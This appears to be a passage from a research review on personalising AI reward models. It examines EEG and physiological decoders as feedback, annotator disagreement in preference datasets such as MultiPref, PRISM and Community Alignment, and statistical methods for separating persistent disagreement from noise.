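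An accuracy of 35% is below the roughly 50% expected from a decoder with no information. This could be chance, especially because the windows overlapped heavily and so provided less independent evidence than their number suggests. It could also mean that the person's body responds in the opposite direction, as Femi's does, in which case reversing the decoder's output would give 65%. For this person and one other, the decoder's estimates of stress and effort fell as the work became more demanding. Debele and colleagues attribute this to poor signal quality, but that doesn't explain the other person, whose accuracy of 84% was the fourth best in the group. It's unclear how a decoder could be so accurate for someone while its estimates moved the wrong way. For five more people, the estimates hardly changed.

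The researchers labeled every window from the interrupted condition as stressful, whatever the participant felt. Yet in the questionnaires, 15 of the original 25 participants described that condition as high in effort and low in stress. So when the decoder failed to find stress in someone, it may have misread their body signals, or the person may have been coping well.

Brain recordings have produced the most impressive results on new people, with published accuracies of up to 97.7% at identifying which emotion a video aroused. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, found a flaw in how researchers obtain such figures. In the datasets they examined, everyone watched the same videos, and each video had a single emotion label. A decoder that can recognise which video someone is watching can therefore give the right label without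 detecting the person's emotion. A leave-one-subject-out test doesn't catch this, because the held-out person watches the same videos as the people in the training data.

Researchers reran three published decoders on one dataset of 15 people and another of 123. A simple classifier could identify the video from a decoder's internal representation of the brain signals 6 to 15 times as often as chance. When the researchers withheld both people and videos, accuracy was 2 to 44 percentage points lower than for new people watching familiar videos. The smallest and largest drops both came from the same task, naming one of nine emotions, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the decoder. These drops are minimum estimates, because the researchers withheld the videos only from the last stage of training, after the earlier stage had used all of them.

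The same thing could easily happen with AI answers. If everyone in a calibration study reads the same 50 answers, a decoder can learn to recognise each answer from the brain's response to it and return the verdict that most readers gave. It would do very well on new readers but would still be a pooled reward model. For Greta, who prefers the answer most people dislike, it would report the majority's verdict as if it had read that verdict from her brain activity. A test would have to use new people and new answers together, and include answers on which people disagree.

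### Error-related potentials as reward

Error-related potentials, the brain's brief responses to a mistake, appear in EEG after other people's mistakes as well as one's own. Rocha and colleagues describe two components that appear when people make mistakes themselves: an early negative one, which researchers take as a sign that the brain has detected the error, and a positive one, which they associate with awareness of it. These responses are attractive for training an AI because a person only has to watch. They are also easier to interpret as good or bad than heart rate, since they indicate that something went wrong. But they depend on expectations, so someone who doesn't know the right action, or who is pleasantly surprised by what happened, may not produce a response that matches their approval.

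Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, argue that these potentials are universal among primates because learning from errors has been so important in evolution, "enabling their use without worrying about individual differences based on learned behavior". Their experiment involved five people. Each watched a computer agent play three simple games: moving a cursor to a target, catching a falling egg and finding its way through a maze. The agent moved every 1.5 seconds, and each single-game session took less than 15 minutes.

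The decoder used the 0.8 seconds of EEG around each move. It filtered out very slow and very fast changes in the signal, combined the electrodes' signals to bring out the difference between responses to right and wrong moves, and classified each move as an error or not. The researchers then tried two ways of turning the decoder's output into a reward.

In the direct method, the agent received a penalty whenever the decoder detected an error potential. This sped up learning, but somebody had to watch every move the agent made. So in the other method people watched only a batch of sample games before training began. An algorithm estimated how good each move was from the decoded labels, allowing for the fact that some labels would be wrong, and turned the estimates into an extra reward. The agent's total reward was

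r = r_game + 3e^(−k/80) × r_brain

where r_game is the game's own reward for winning, r_brain is the extra reward and k is the number of training episodes so far. The weight on the brain's contribution starts at 3 and falls to about 1.1 after 80 episodes. Xu and colleagues report that the agent learned 2.25 times as fast with brain feedback, and that the method using sample games needed 76% fewer labelled moves.

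The fading weight protects the agent from the decoder's mistakes because training eventually depends on the game's own reward. This protection isn't available for most of what people want from a language model, because qualities such as kindness can't be measured independently of human judgement.

A decoder trained on one game also worked on another without retraining. This doesn't show that it would work on another person, and five people are too few to establish how universal the signal is.

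In a comparison experiment, online workers pressed keys to mark each move in the maze as right or wrong. Workers who labelled at least half the moves caught 53% of the wrong ones at the same pace of one move every 1.5 seconds, and 22% when the agent moved every half second. Brain signals did better, but they were recorded from volunteers in a laboratory, while the online workers were anonymous and used their own computers, so some of the difference may come from differences in attention.

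Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting four obstacles. Their EEG data came from a public dataset in which 12 people had watched a real robot make mistakes. For each person, the researchers trained a small neural network on two-second segments of the other 11 people's recordings (leave-one-subject-out training). The network estimated the probability p that the person had perceived an error, and the arm received 1 − p as an additional reward.

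The decoder was right 70% to 90% of the time for most people but barely better than chance for a few, which suggests that individual differences matter. The researchers still report good results across the group. Late in training, robot arms given only a sparse reward for success and avoiding collisions never completed the task. Arms with brain feedback completed it 39% of the time, and arms with a detailed hand-written reward 54% of the time. Brain feedback produced higher total rewards than the hand-written reward for some of the 12 people and lower total rewards for others. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* describes the same experiment with the same numbers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

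### Does it work for people whose signals decode poorly?

A follow-up makes the boldest claim about individual differences. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, conclude that brain feedback speeds up learning even with people whose signals the decoder reads only moderately well. They used the same 12 recordings with a similar robot task, and changed the reward to

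r = r_task + α(0.5 − p)

where r_task is the sparse reward, p is the probability of a perceived error and α is the weight on the brain signal. An undecided decoder, with p = 0.5, now adds nothing.

In principle the claim is reasonable. Suppose the decoder gives a firm verdict on every action, with p either 0 or 1, and is right with probability a whether the action is good or bad. A good action then earns a − 0.5 on average from the brain signal and a bad one 0.5 − a, before multiplying by α. The gap between them is

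(a − 0.5) − (0.5 − a) = 2a − 1

At 90% accuracy the gap is 0.8, at 70% it is 0.4 and at 55% it is 0.1. The lower accuracies shrink the gap without reversing it, so an agent can still learn if it gets enough feedback. But to pick out the good action as reliably at 55% as at 90%, it needs roughly 175 times as many judgements, because the gap is smaller and the noise is larger. For a non-responder, at 50%, the gap is zero and no amount of feedback helps. At 35%, the effort score of the hardest person to decode in the office study, the gap is −0.3, and the agent would learn to repeat its mistakes.

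The experiment itself doesn't settle whether this happens in practice. These are the results for different weights:

| Weight on brain signal (α) | Success rate (± spread) | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 |

The best weight raised the success rate from 22% to 37%, but the spread is larger than the average in every row. Kim and colleagues also conclude that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but collisions rose at 0.1 and 0.2 and fell only slightly at 0.3. In their earlier paper, 0.7 was the best of the three weights tried, while here the benefit shrank at 0.4 and a weight of 0.5 did harm. The change from 1 − p to 0.5 − p only subtracts a constant, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference. Kim and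 colleagues suggest that the best weight may depend on the task and the decoder. This is plausible, but it would mean that a developer couldn't know the right weight for a new user in advance.

A more basic problem is that none of the 12 people saw the simulated arm. The researchers replayed EEG recorded while the participants watched another robot, and the paper doesn't explain how recorded segments were matched to the arm's movements. If the segments played in order, the EEG was unrelated to what the arm was doing. If the researchers chose segments according to whether the arm had made a mistake, the feedback came from a rule in the simulator, with noise added by the EEG. Neither method tests whether a person's brain signals can guide a robot they are watching.

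The researchers compared brain feedback only with having no extra reward. They also needed to train some arms on shuffled brain signals as a control and show that these learned more slowly, because extra reward can change how an agent explores even when it carries no information.

The per-person results are also weaker evidence than they look. With α set to 0.3, the researchers trained the arm five times for each of the 12 people and found faster learning for nearly all of them. But any two of the 12 decoders shared ten of their 11 training subjects, so the 12 results are far from independent. The paper plots each person's learning curve but doesn't give their decoding accuracy, so readers can't check whether the arm also learned faster for people whose signals were decoded poorly. Similar curves for people with good and bad decoders would be a little suspicious because, by the calculation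 above, bad decoders should help much less.

The experiment supports only the modest conclusion that a noisy extra reward may speed up learning in a simulation that already rewards success. It is still unclear whether a person with a weak error potential could teach a robot anything. To find out, researchers would have to let such people watch the robot they are meant to teach.

### Training language models on brain signals

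*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes using brain signals in the training of large general-purpose models. In "reinforcement learning from human brain", a person looks at a model's finished output while a scanner records activity in parts of the brain involved in valuing things, and developers use that activity to align the model. The paper argues that neuroimaging might be worth its cost because ordinary human feedback is already expensive and slow, and that a continuous brain signal might allow smoother training than separate ratings do.

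A continuous signal isn't necessarily more informative. A person reading an answer in a scanner could also press a button to say whether they like it, and a decoder built to reproduce that verdict can at best match the button press and will usually do worse. To be more useful, brain signals would have to add information that the button doesn't provide, such as which sentence of a long answer went wrong or a reaction the person is too polite to report.

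Individual differences would be easier to handle with paid annotators than with ordinary users. The same annotators can come back on several days and give explicit ratings alongside the scans, and developers need this data to find each person's baseline, sensitivity and direction. Annotators can also agree to the recording, which matters because people can't easily withhold these signals and others could use them to influence people without their noticing.

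A pooled decoder would create a new kind of unfairness among the annotators. When Ana and Ben press buttons, her preference for the short answer and his equally strong preference for the detailed one cancel. Suppose instead that a decoder reads their preferences, and is right about Ana 90% of the time and about Ben 55% of the time. Ana then contributes a gap of 0.8 in favour of the short answer and Ben a gap of only 0.1 in favour of the detailed one, so the average favours the short answer by 0.35. The pooled reward would systematically favour the tastes of people whose brains are easy to decode, and Ben would be treated like a minority user even if his taste were as common as Ana's.

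Dividing each person's reward by their own 2a − 1 would restore the balance, but developers would need enough explicit ratings from each annotator to estimate a. The division would also multiply the noise in Ben's reward by ten. For a non-responder, 2a − 1 is zero, so developers couldn't divide by it and would have to go back to asking that person for ratings.

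## What annotators disagree about

Asking people for explicit judgements avoids having to interpret their bodily signals, but they still disagree. Public preference datasets have tended to hide this disagreement, because either a single annotator judged each pair of answers or several did and the publishers released only a combined verdict. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two such datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and marked one answer as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the helpfulness of both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers inferred a preference from the difference. The original public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

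The researchers call a pair *diverging* if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

### Ten sources of disagreement

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten sources of disagreement in four classes. A pair can have several sources, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

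| Class | Source | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
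| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts, broken output | 14% | 24% |

When a task is underspecified, the model has to guess what the user meant. For example, one user told it to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), a request that can reasonably be read in two ways. One answer described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

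Annotators who agree about what the user meant can still disagree about style. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model listed factors to consider in 356 words and another replied in 53 words that it depends on the person. Annotators also disagree about refusals. In a typical case, the prompt was about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer rejected the idea while the other offered some ways. Errors also lead to disagreement because not everyone notices them. The two answers to a question about an algorithm in number theory confidently named different unsuitable methods, and an annotator who couldn't check them would have had to choose on other grounds.

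More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or how to interpret an underspecified request. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, although standard training treats it as annotator error.

That conclusion is plausible, but the researchers assigned the causes themselves, without asking the annotators. When three of the researchers labelled the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement was only moderate (about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Many pairs of answers also differ in length, which doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement.

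*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) offers stronger evidence about style because it measures how style affects each annotator's choices. Its method finds recurring differences between paired answers, such as the use of emojis, and estimates how much each difference affects each person's choices. The paper applies this method to Community Alignment, a large dataset described below. The most divisive feature by far was whether an answer used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Paragraphs lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 percentage points on average, yet an estimated 18% of annotators preferred them. A pooled reward model would learn to score lists higher for everyone, including those annotators.

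*Beyond Consensus* (2026) instead sorts disagreement by whether it comes from the data, the task or the annotator, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some labels express no preference at all. We can't tell from the votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 how much of the disagreement would last, or whether the annotators understood "helpful" in the same way.

### How reward models score divided pairs

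Ideally, a reward model would strongly favour one answer when people agree and give the two answers similar scores when they don't. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref, using either the majority vote on each pair or every individual vote. They then measured the probability each model assigned to its preferred answer on pairs it had not seen. A probability of 0.5 would mean that the model scored both answers equally.

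| Annotators' votes | Trained on majority verdicts | Trained on all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Mostly called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 |

The model trained on majority verdicts was slightly more confident about pairs on which annotators diverged than about pairs with a clear winner. This is partly because a vote of three to one and a vote of four to none produce the same majority verdict. Training on all the votes preserves that difference, but it lowered the model's confidence by about the same amount for both kinds of pair.

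Ana and Ben's opposite picks cancel and leave a reward gap of zero, but in that example the model has many votes on the pair it is scoring. It has no votes on a new pair, so it must rely on general patterns, perhaps that people tend to like longer answers. Such a pattern can predict which answer is likely to win without showing how many people will object.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a spread of rewards for each answer as well as an average. They tested how often a model rates a random diverging pair as more contested than a random pair on which people agree. Guessing would score 0.5. The ordinary reward models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The new kind did modestly better, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted preferences just as accurately. A developer could use such a model to flag questions on which people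 are likely to disagree, but it can't identify which person wants which answer.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people rated each of 750 answers to open-ended questions. Reward models' scores correlated less with the average rating on the answers that raters disagreed about most. Even a perfect model should show some of this drop, because an average of widely scattered ratings is less precise.

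Developers often use another language model as a judge to test finished systems, and the same problem arises there. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs on which annotators diverged, about as often as in pairs on which they agreed (73.1%). When one answer complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Test scores may therefore fall when a developer deliberately makes a system cautious on divisive requests.

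### PRISM

To study how particular people differ, researchers need to know who gave each judgement. The two main public datasets that record this are PRISM and Community Alignment.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from an AI. The researchers then asked each of them for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest.

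The British and American samples roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and smaller samples cover other regions. All participants spoke English, and as a group they are more White, Western and educated than the world's population.

Because participants chose their own topics, differences in their ratings could reflect different questions. The researchers therefore looked for people who had asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed when the question was the same. In the American sample, even the most popular model would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others picked at random.

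PRISM told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so that length would not sway the ratings. This made other differences easier to study, but it also left annotators little opportunity to disagree about length, the most common source of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

### When the candidate answers are too alike

The same problem affects features other than length, because people can only express a preference between answers they see. Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's *measurable* preferences, which concern features that vary between the candidate answers, from its *expressed* preferences, which concern features that predict what people chose. If both answers in every pair are secular, we can't tell from the dataset whether anyone would have liked a religious one.

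*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular reminder that healing takes time. Suppose the model offers a religious annotator two secular replies. The annotator picks the warmer one, and the dataset records a preference for warmth. A million more such comparisons would not reveal the wish for a religious reply. Per-person calibration would not help either, because that person's own data doesn't contain the preference.

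To see how often this might happen, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four replies to each. One was a Llama model's default reply. For most requests, the other three covered the two ends and the middle of one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and participation in decisions.

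People's choices varied widely on both dimensions within every country, but the countries looked much alike. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models and had another model classify the answers. In English, almost all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The models matched the preference scores of only 41% of people, those who scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models did.

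The other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' answers. Participants chose the default Llama reply 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, with the other countries in between, whereas random choice would give 25%. The main analysis excludes choices of the default reply because it usually leaned secular or toward self-expression, which gave that side two of the four options.

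Leaving out the default choices also makes the individual scores noisy. About 14 of the 20 requests concerned the two dimensions, or roughly seven each if they were evenly divided. For a typical American, only about three per dimension remain once the default choices are removed. With so few choices, someone with no particular leaning could easily look traditional. The models' scores are averages over the full set of requests, so some of the contrast between varied humans and uniform models probably comes from how they were measured. The survey better supports a narrower claim, that people often choose kinds of answer that the models seldom give unprompted.

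Developers usually generate candidate answers by sampling independently from a model, with some randomness in the wording. On average across the 21 models, a set of four such answers contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. More randomness didn't reliably help, since different words can express the same values.

Using several models may not help much if they give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended questions 50 times each, and measured similarity on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of model-question pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82.

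Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison exaggerates the problem, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. Among answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. The original answers passed that threshold two to three times as often, so the shared question explains only part of their similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the replies mentioned a river, but others compared time to a pickpocket, a fire or a glacier. They also found that a suitable prompt makes the answers more varied.

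### Negatively correlated sampling

Zhang, Milli and colleagues use the same ability to build better candidate sets. In *negatively correlated sampling*, including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely to appear in the set. Independent sampling draws each answer without regard to the others, so the most common kind can easily fill all four places.

They achieve this by asking a single model to write all four answers at once and to make them "represent diverse values", without naming any particular values. The share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

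By a rough calculation, this is a large change. If each independently sampled answer had a 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four would include at least one about 15% of the time. For 60% of sets to include one, an annotator would have to read more than 20 answers per request.

The researchers next tested whether the more varied sets make preferences easier to learn. They paired requests from PRISM with three sets of candidate answers: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. A judge model chose the answer that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained language models on those choices. They measured how often the trained model's answers fitted the value better than the original model's did, with 50% meaning no change.

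For traditional values, direct preference optimization on the smaller of two Llama models gave 49% with independent samples from one model, 56% with answers from 21 models and 81% with negatively correlated samples. Most other combinations of value and training method also improved, some only slightly. The new samples did worse than PRISM's original answers in one case, 43% compared with 49%, when the researchers gave the smaller model ten examples of survival-oriented answers instead of retraining it.

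The judge model chose the training answers and graded the results in place of people. The experiment therefore shows that varied candidates make a consistent preference learnable, but it didn't test how consistently real annotators would express one.

### Community Alignment

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. These came from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, not from the 15,000 people in the survey. At the start of each conversation, an annotator chose among three negatively correlated answers and one default Llama answer. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing.

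| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People giving feedback | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| People per prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 of the prompts |

Community Alignment is better suited to fitting per-person reward models because it has more comparisons per person. The shared prompts let researchers see how people divide over the same answers.

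The two datasets also record different kinds of preferences. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question, while Community Alignment's are fairly consistent in style but differ more in content and values. A reward model fitted to either dataset alone will therefore miss some of the ways people differ.

Asking a model for answers that express diverse values may also create misleading comparisons. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, even though 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues examined the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. A model told to vary its values will probably include some where they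 are irrelevant. A reward model could then learn to penalise mentions of the environment even when a user asks how to cut their household's emissions. To avoid this, developers need to include requests for which the value is relevant, so that annotators who reject it do so because they dislike it and not because it is off topic.

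## Telling lasting disagreement from noise

Suppose 100 people each choose once between answers A and B, and the vote splits 50–50. Everyone may be undecided, leaning toward A one day and B the next. There may instead be two groups with firm, opposite preferences, whose members would choose the same way every time. Or nobody may have a preference, and people click at random because the form requires a choice.

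These three cases call for different responses. If everyone is undecided, a pooled reward model that scores the answers equally represents each person correctly. If people are split into two camps, equal scores are wrong for everyone, and only per-group or per-person calibration can help. If nobody has a preference, the developer should probably spend the money on a different question.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that when people answer anonymously, answer only once and have to choose an option, no analysis of their votes can tell lasting disagreement from noise.

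### Three quantities behind a vote

A choice of A scores +1 and a choice of B scores −1, and m is the average score one person would get if asked the same question many times. Someone who picks A 75% of the time has an m of 0.5. Someone with no preference, who has to choose at random, has an m of 0.

The theorem concerns three quantities. The overall lean, μ, is the average of m across people. *Persistent disagreement*, τ, is the variance of m across people, so it is zero if everyone has the same tendency, however weak. The last quantity, α, is the share of responses that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it. In the three worlds they look like this:

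| World | μ | τ | α | Two people differ | One person reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone undecided | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Two firm camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| No preference, forced choice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The chance that a random person picks A is (1 + μ)/2, so the votes determine μ. They don't determine the other two quantities, which can take any values from zero up that satisfy

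α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

A lopsided vote has the same problem. If A wins by 70 to 30, μ is 0.4 and τ could be 0, with every person picking A 70% of the time. But τ could also be 0.84, with 70% of people always picking A and the rest always picking B. More voters would make the estimate of μ more precise without narrowing the range for τ. Any rule that uses only the votes to distinguish two such cases will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

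Saravanan and colleagues assume that people without a preference choose A and B equally often. If these people favour one side, for example by clicking whichever answer is on the left, we can't reliably estimate even μ from the votes.

### Asking the same person twice

The table suggests testing for lasting disagreement by asking the same person the same question twice. Two people disagree equally often in all three worlds, but one person changes their answer only when there are no groups with fixed preferences.

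To see what the test measures, multiply two scores together. The product is +1 if the choices match and −1 if they differ, so the chance that they differ is (1 − the average product)/2. For two people picked at random, the average product is μ². For one person asked twice it is m², which averages μ² + τ across people. Subtracting one chance from the other gives

(1 − μ²)/2 − (1 − μ² − τ)/2 = τ/2

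In words, the rate at which two people differ, minus the rate at which one person reverses, is half the persistent disagreement.

Suppose two people differ on 40% of pairs and one person reverses their own choice on 32%. Persistent disagreement is twice the difference, or 2 × (0.40 − 0.32) = 0.16. The total variance of the labels, 1 − μ², is twice the 40%, or 0.80. Persistent disagreement therefore makes up 20% of the variance, and within-person noise makes up the other 80%. Most of the apparent disagreement would be of no use for personal calibration.

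The 40% in this example is invented. The 32% comes from a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Because participants judged answers to their own questions, the study can't show how often two people disagree about the same pair.

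The 75 comparisons are too few to settle much. Even if they were independent, the true reversal rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 22% and 43%. With the invented 40%, the persistent share could be anything from zero to nearly half. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 32% may be moves to a tie rather than reversals. If half of them were, and a forced choice had split those evenly between reversals and repeats of the original choice, the reversal rate would be 24% and the persistent share would double to 40%.

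The test also assumes that only the person's underlying tendency links the first and second answers. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes lasting disagreement look larger than it is. Someone who always picks the option on the left also looks perfectly consistent, unless the researchers swap the order the second time.

### Why an "abstain" option is also needed

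Asking the same question twice can't separate people who are undecided from people with no preference, because both reverse their answers half the time. An "abstain" option can, since the share of people who use it is an estimate of α. A developer would still need to repeat questions, because neither people in firm camps nor undecided people would abstain, and the option alone couldn't distinguish them.

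Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions that had the same votes but needed one of three treatments: averaging out the noise, personalising or asking for more information. A rule that used only the votes chose the right treatment about as often as guessing. Asking the same people again identified the questions that needed personalising, and allowing abstentions identified those where many people had no preference. Only a rule that used both repeats and abstentions reliably chose the right treatment in all three cases. The data came from their own model, so the results check the mathematics but not how people behave. An abstention is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the answers are equally good, that they are too different to compare or that the person would rather not say.

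### When two answers per person are not enough

Two judgments from each person are enough to estimate persistent disagreement, but not to find out which answer has the higher average reward. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by a reward gap of 1 and the other 30% prefer B by a gap of 3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people in the larger group pick A 73% of the time and people in the smaller group pick it 5% of the time. A gets about 53% of the votes, even though B's average reward is 0.2 higher. If everyone instead had the same slight preference for A, A could get the same share of the votes and would have the higher average reward.

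Repeated comparisons help because people with a strong preference rarely reverse it. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many repeated comparisons each person must make on the same task. Let Δ be the smallest difference in average reward that the developer wants to detect. The obvious method estimates each person's reward gap from their choices, caps that estimate at the largest gap considered possible, and averages across people. This method can require a number of repeats per person proportional to 1/Δ², because the cap biases the estimates and adding people doesn't remove the bias.

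Better methods need a number that grows only with log(1/Δ), and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this. One of them gives a person who picks A in W out of d repeats the score

H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

Someone who picks A three times out of four scores 1.83 − 1 = 0.83. A single score is crude, but the bias in the average over many people shrinks exponentially as d grows. Another method varies the number of repeats at random, so the average number of answers per person stays fixed however small Δ is.

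That makes repeats much more practical than they first appear, but the result depends on generous assumptions. The repeats must be independent, and the rationality parameter β must be known and the same for everyone. Because it uses the same β for everyone, the method would underestimate the strength of Elif's preferences. Existing datasets also have far too few votes per person. Aiyer and Shao point out that a 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare models' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

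### How often people change their answers

The largest retest here concerns moral choices, not AI answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six comparisons came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their details to make the repeats harder to recognise.

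When people answered the same comparison repeatedly, on average between 6% and 20% of a person's answers differed from their usual answer. If this rate were the same for everyone, two answers from the same person to the same comparison would differ about 11% to 32% of the time. These people had passed every attention check and kept coming back, so ordinary annotators may be less consistent.

Answers were most stable when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient, and less stable when the details were evenly balanced. People who considered more details or thought for longer changed their answers more. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. The link with difficulty doesn't establish that by itself, because the Bradley–Terry formula also predicts more reversals when two rewards are close. But it does show that a reversal may reflect the comparison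 more than how careful the person was.

Some people's priorities also shifted between sessions. Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer details, perhaps because they were getting tired or had worked out what mattered to them. A developer should ignore the effects of tiredness but follow a considered change of mind. The choices alone don't show which happened, and the repeat test counts both as within-person noise.

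### Answers without a settled preference

The discussion so far has assumed that a person's answers reflect some tendency to prefer A or B, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often don't. They say developers should find out whether responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on about sixty years of research on surveys and decisions to describe three ways a response can mislead.

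Three problems make it hard to tell lasting disagreement from noise. The first is the *non-attitude*, an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to some political questions were almost unrelated to their earlier answers. The second is the *constructed preference*, which a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate. The third is that people can understand a word such as "helpful" differently.

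Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in the PRISM feedback data in which one person scored the same model's identical reply to an identical message at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes. In one of these, a person gave a polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could reasonably see as balanced or evasive.

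The examples are persuasive, but they don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only cases that were already inconsistent. They also used their own judgment to decide whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. PRISM's participants rated opening replies alongside others, so even a score for a greeting may have depended on the other replies shown with it.

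The overall rates of inconsistent scoring are also hard to interpret. In one count, 136 of 683 similar pairs from PRISM (20%) had inconsistent scores, and in another, about 24,000 of 44,000 (55%) did. The larger count probably includes different replies to the same message, and a person can like one reply more than another without being inconsistent.

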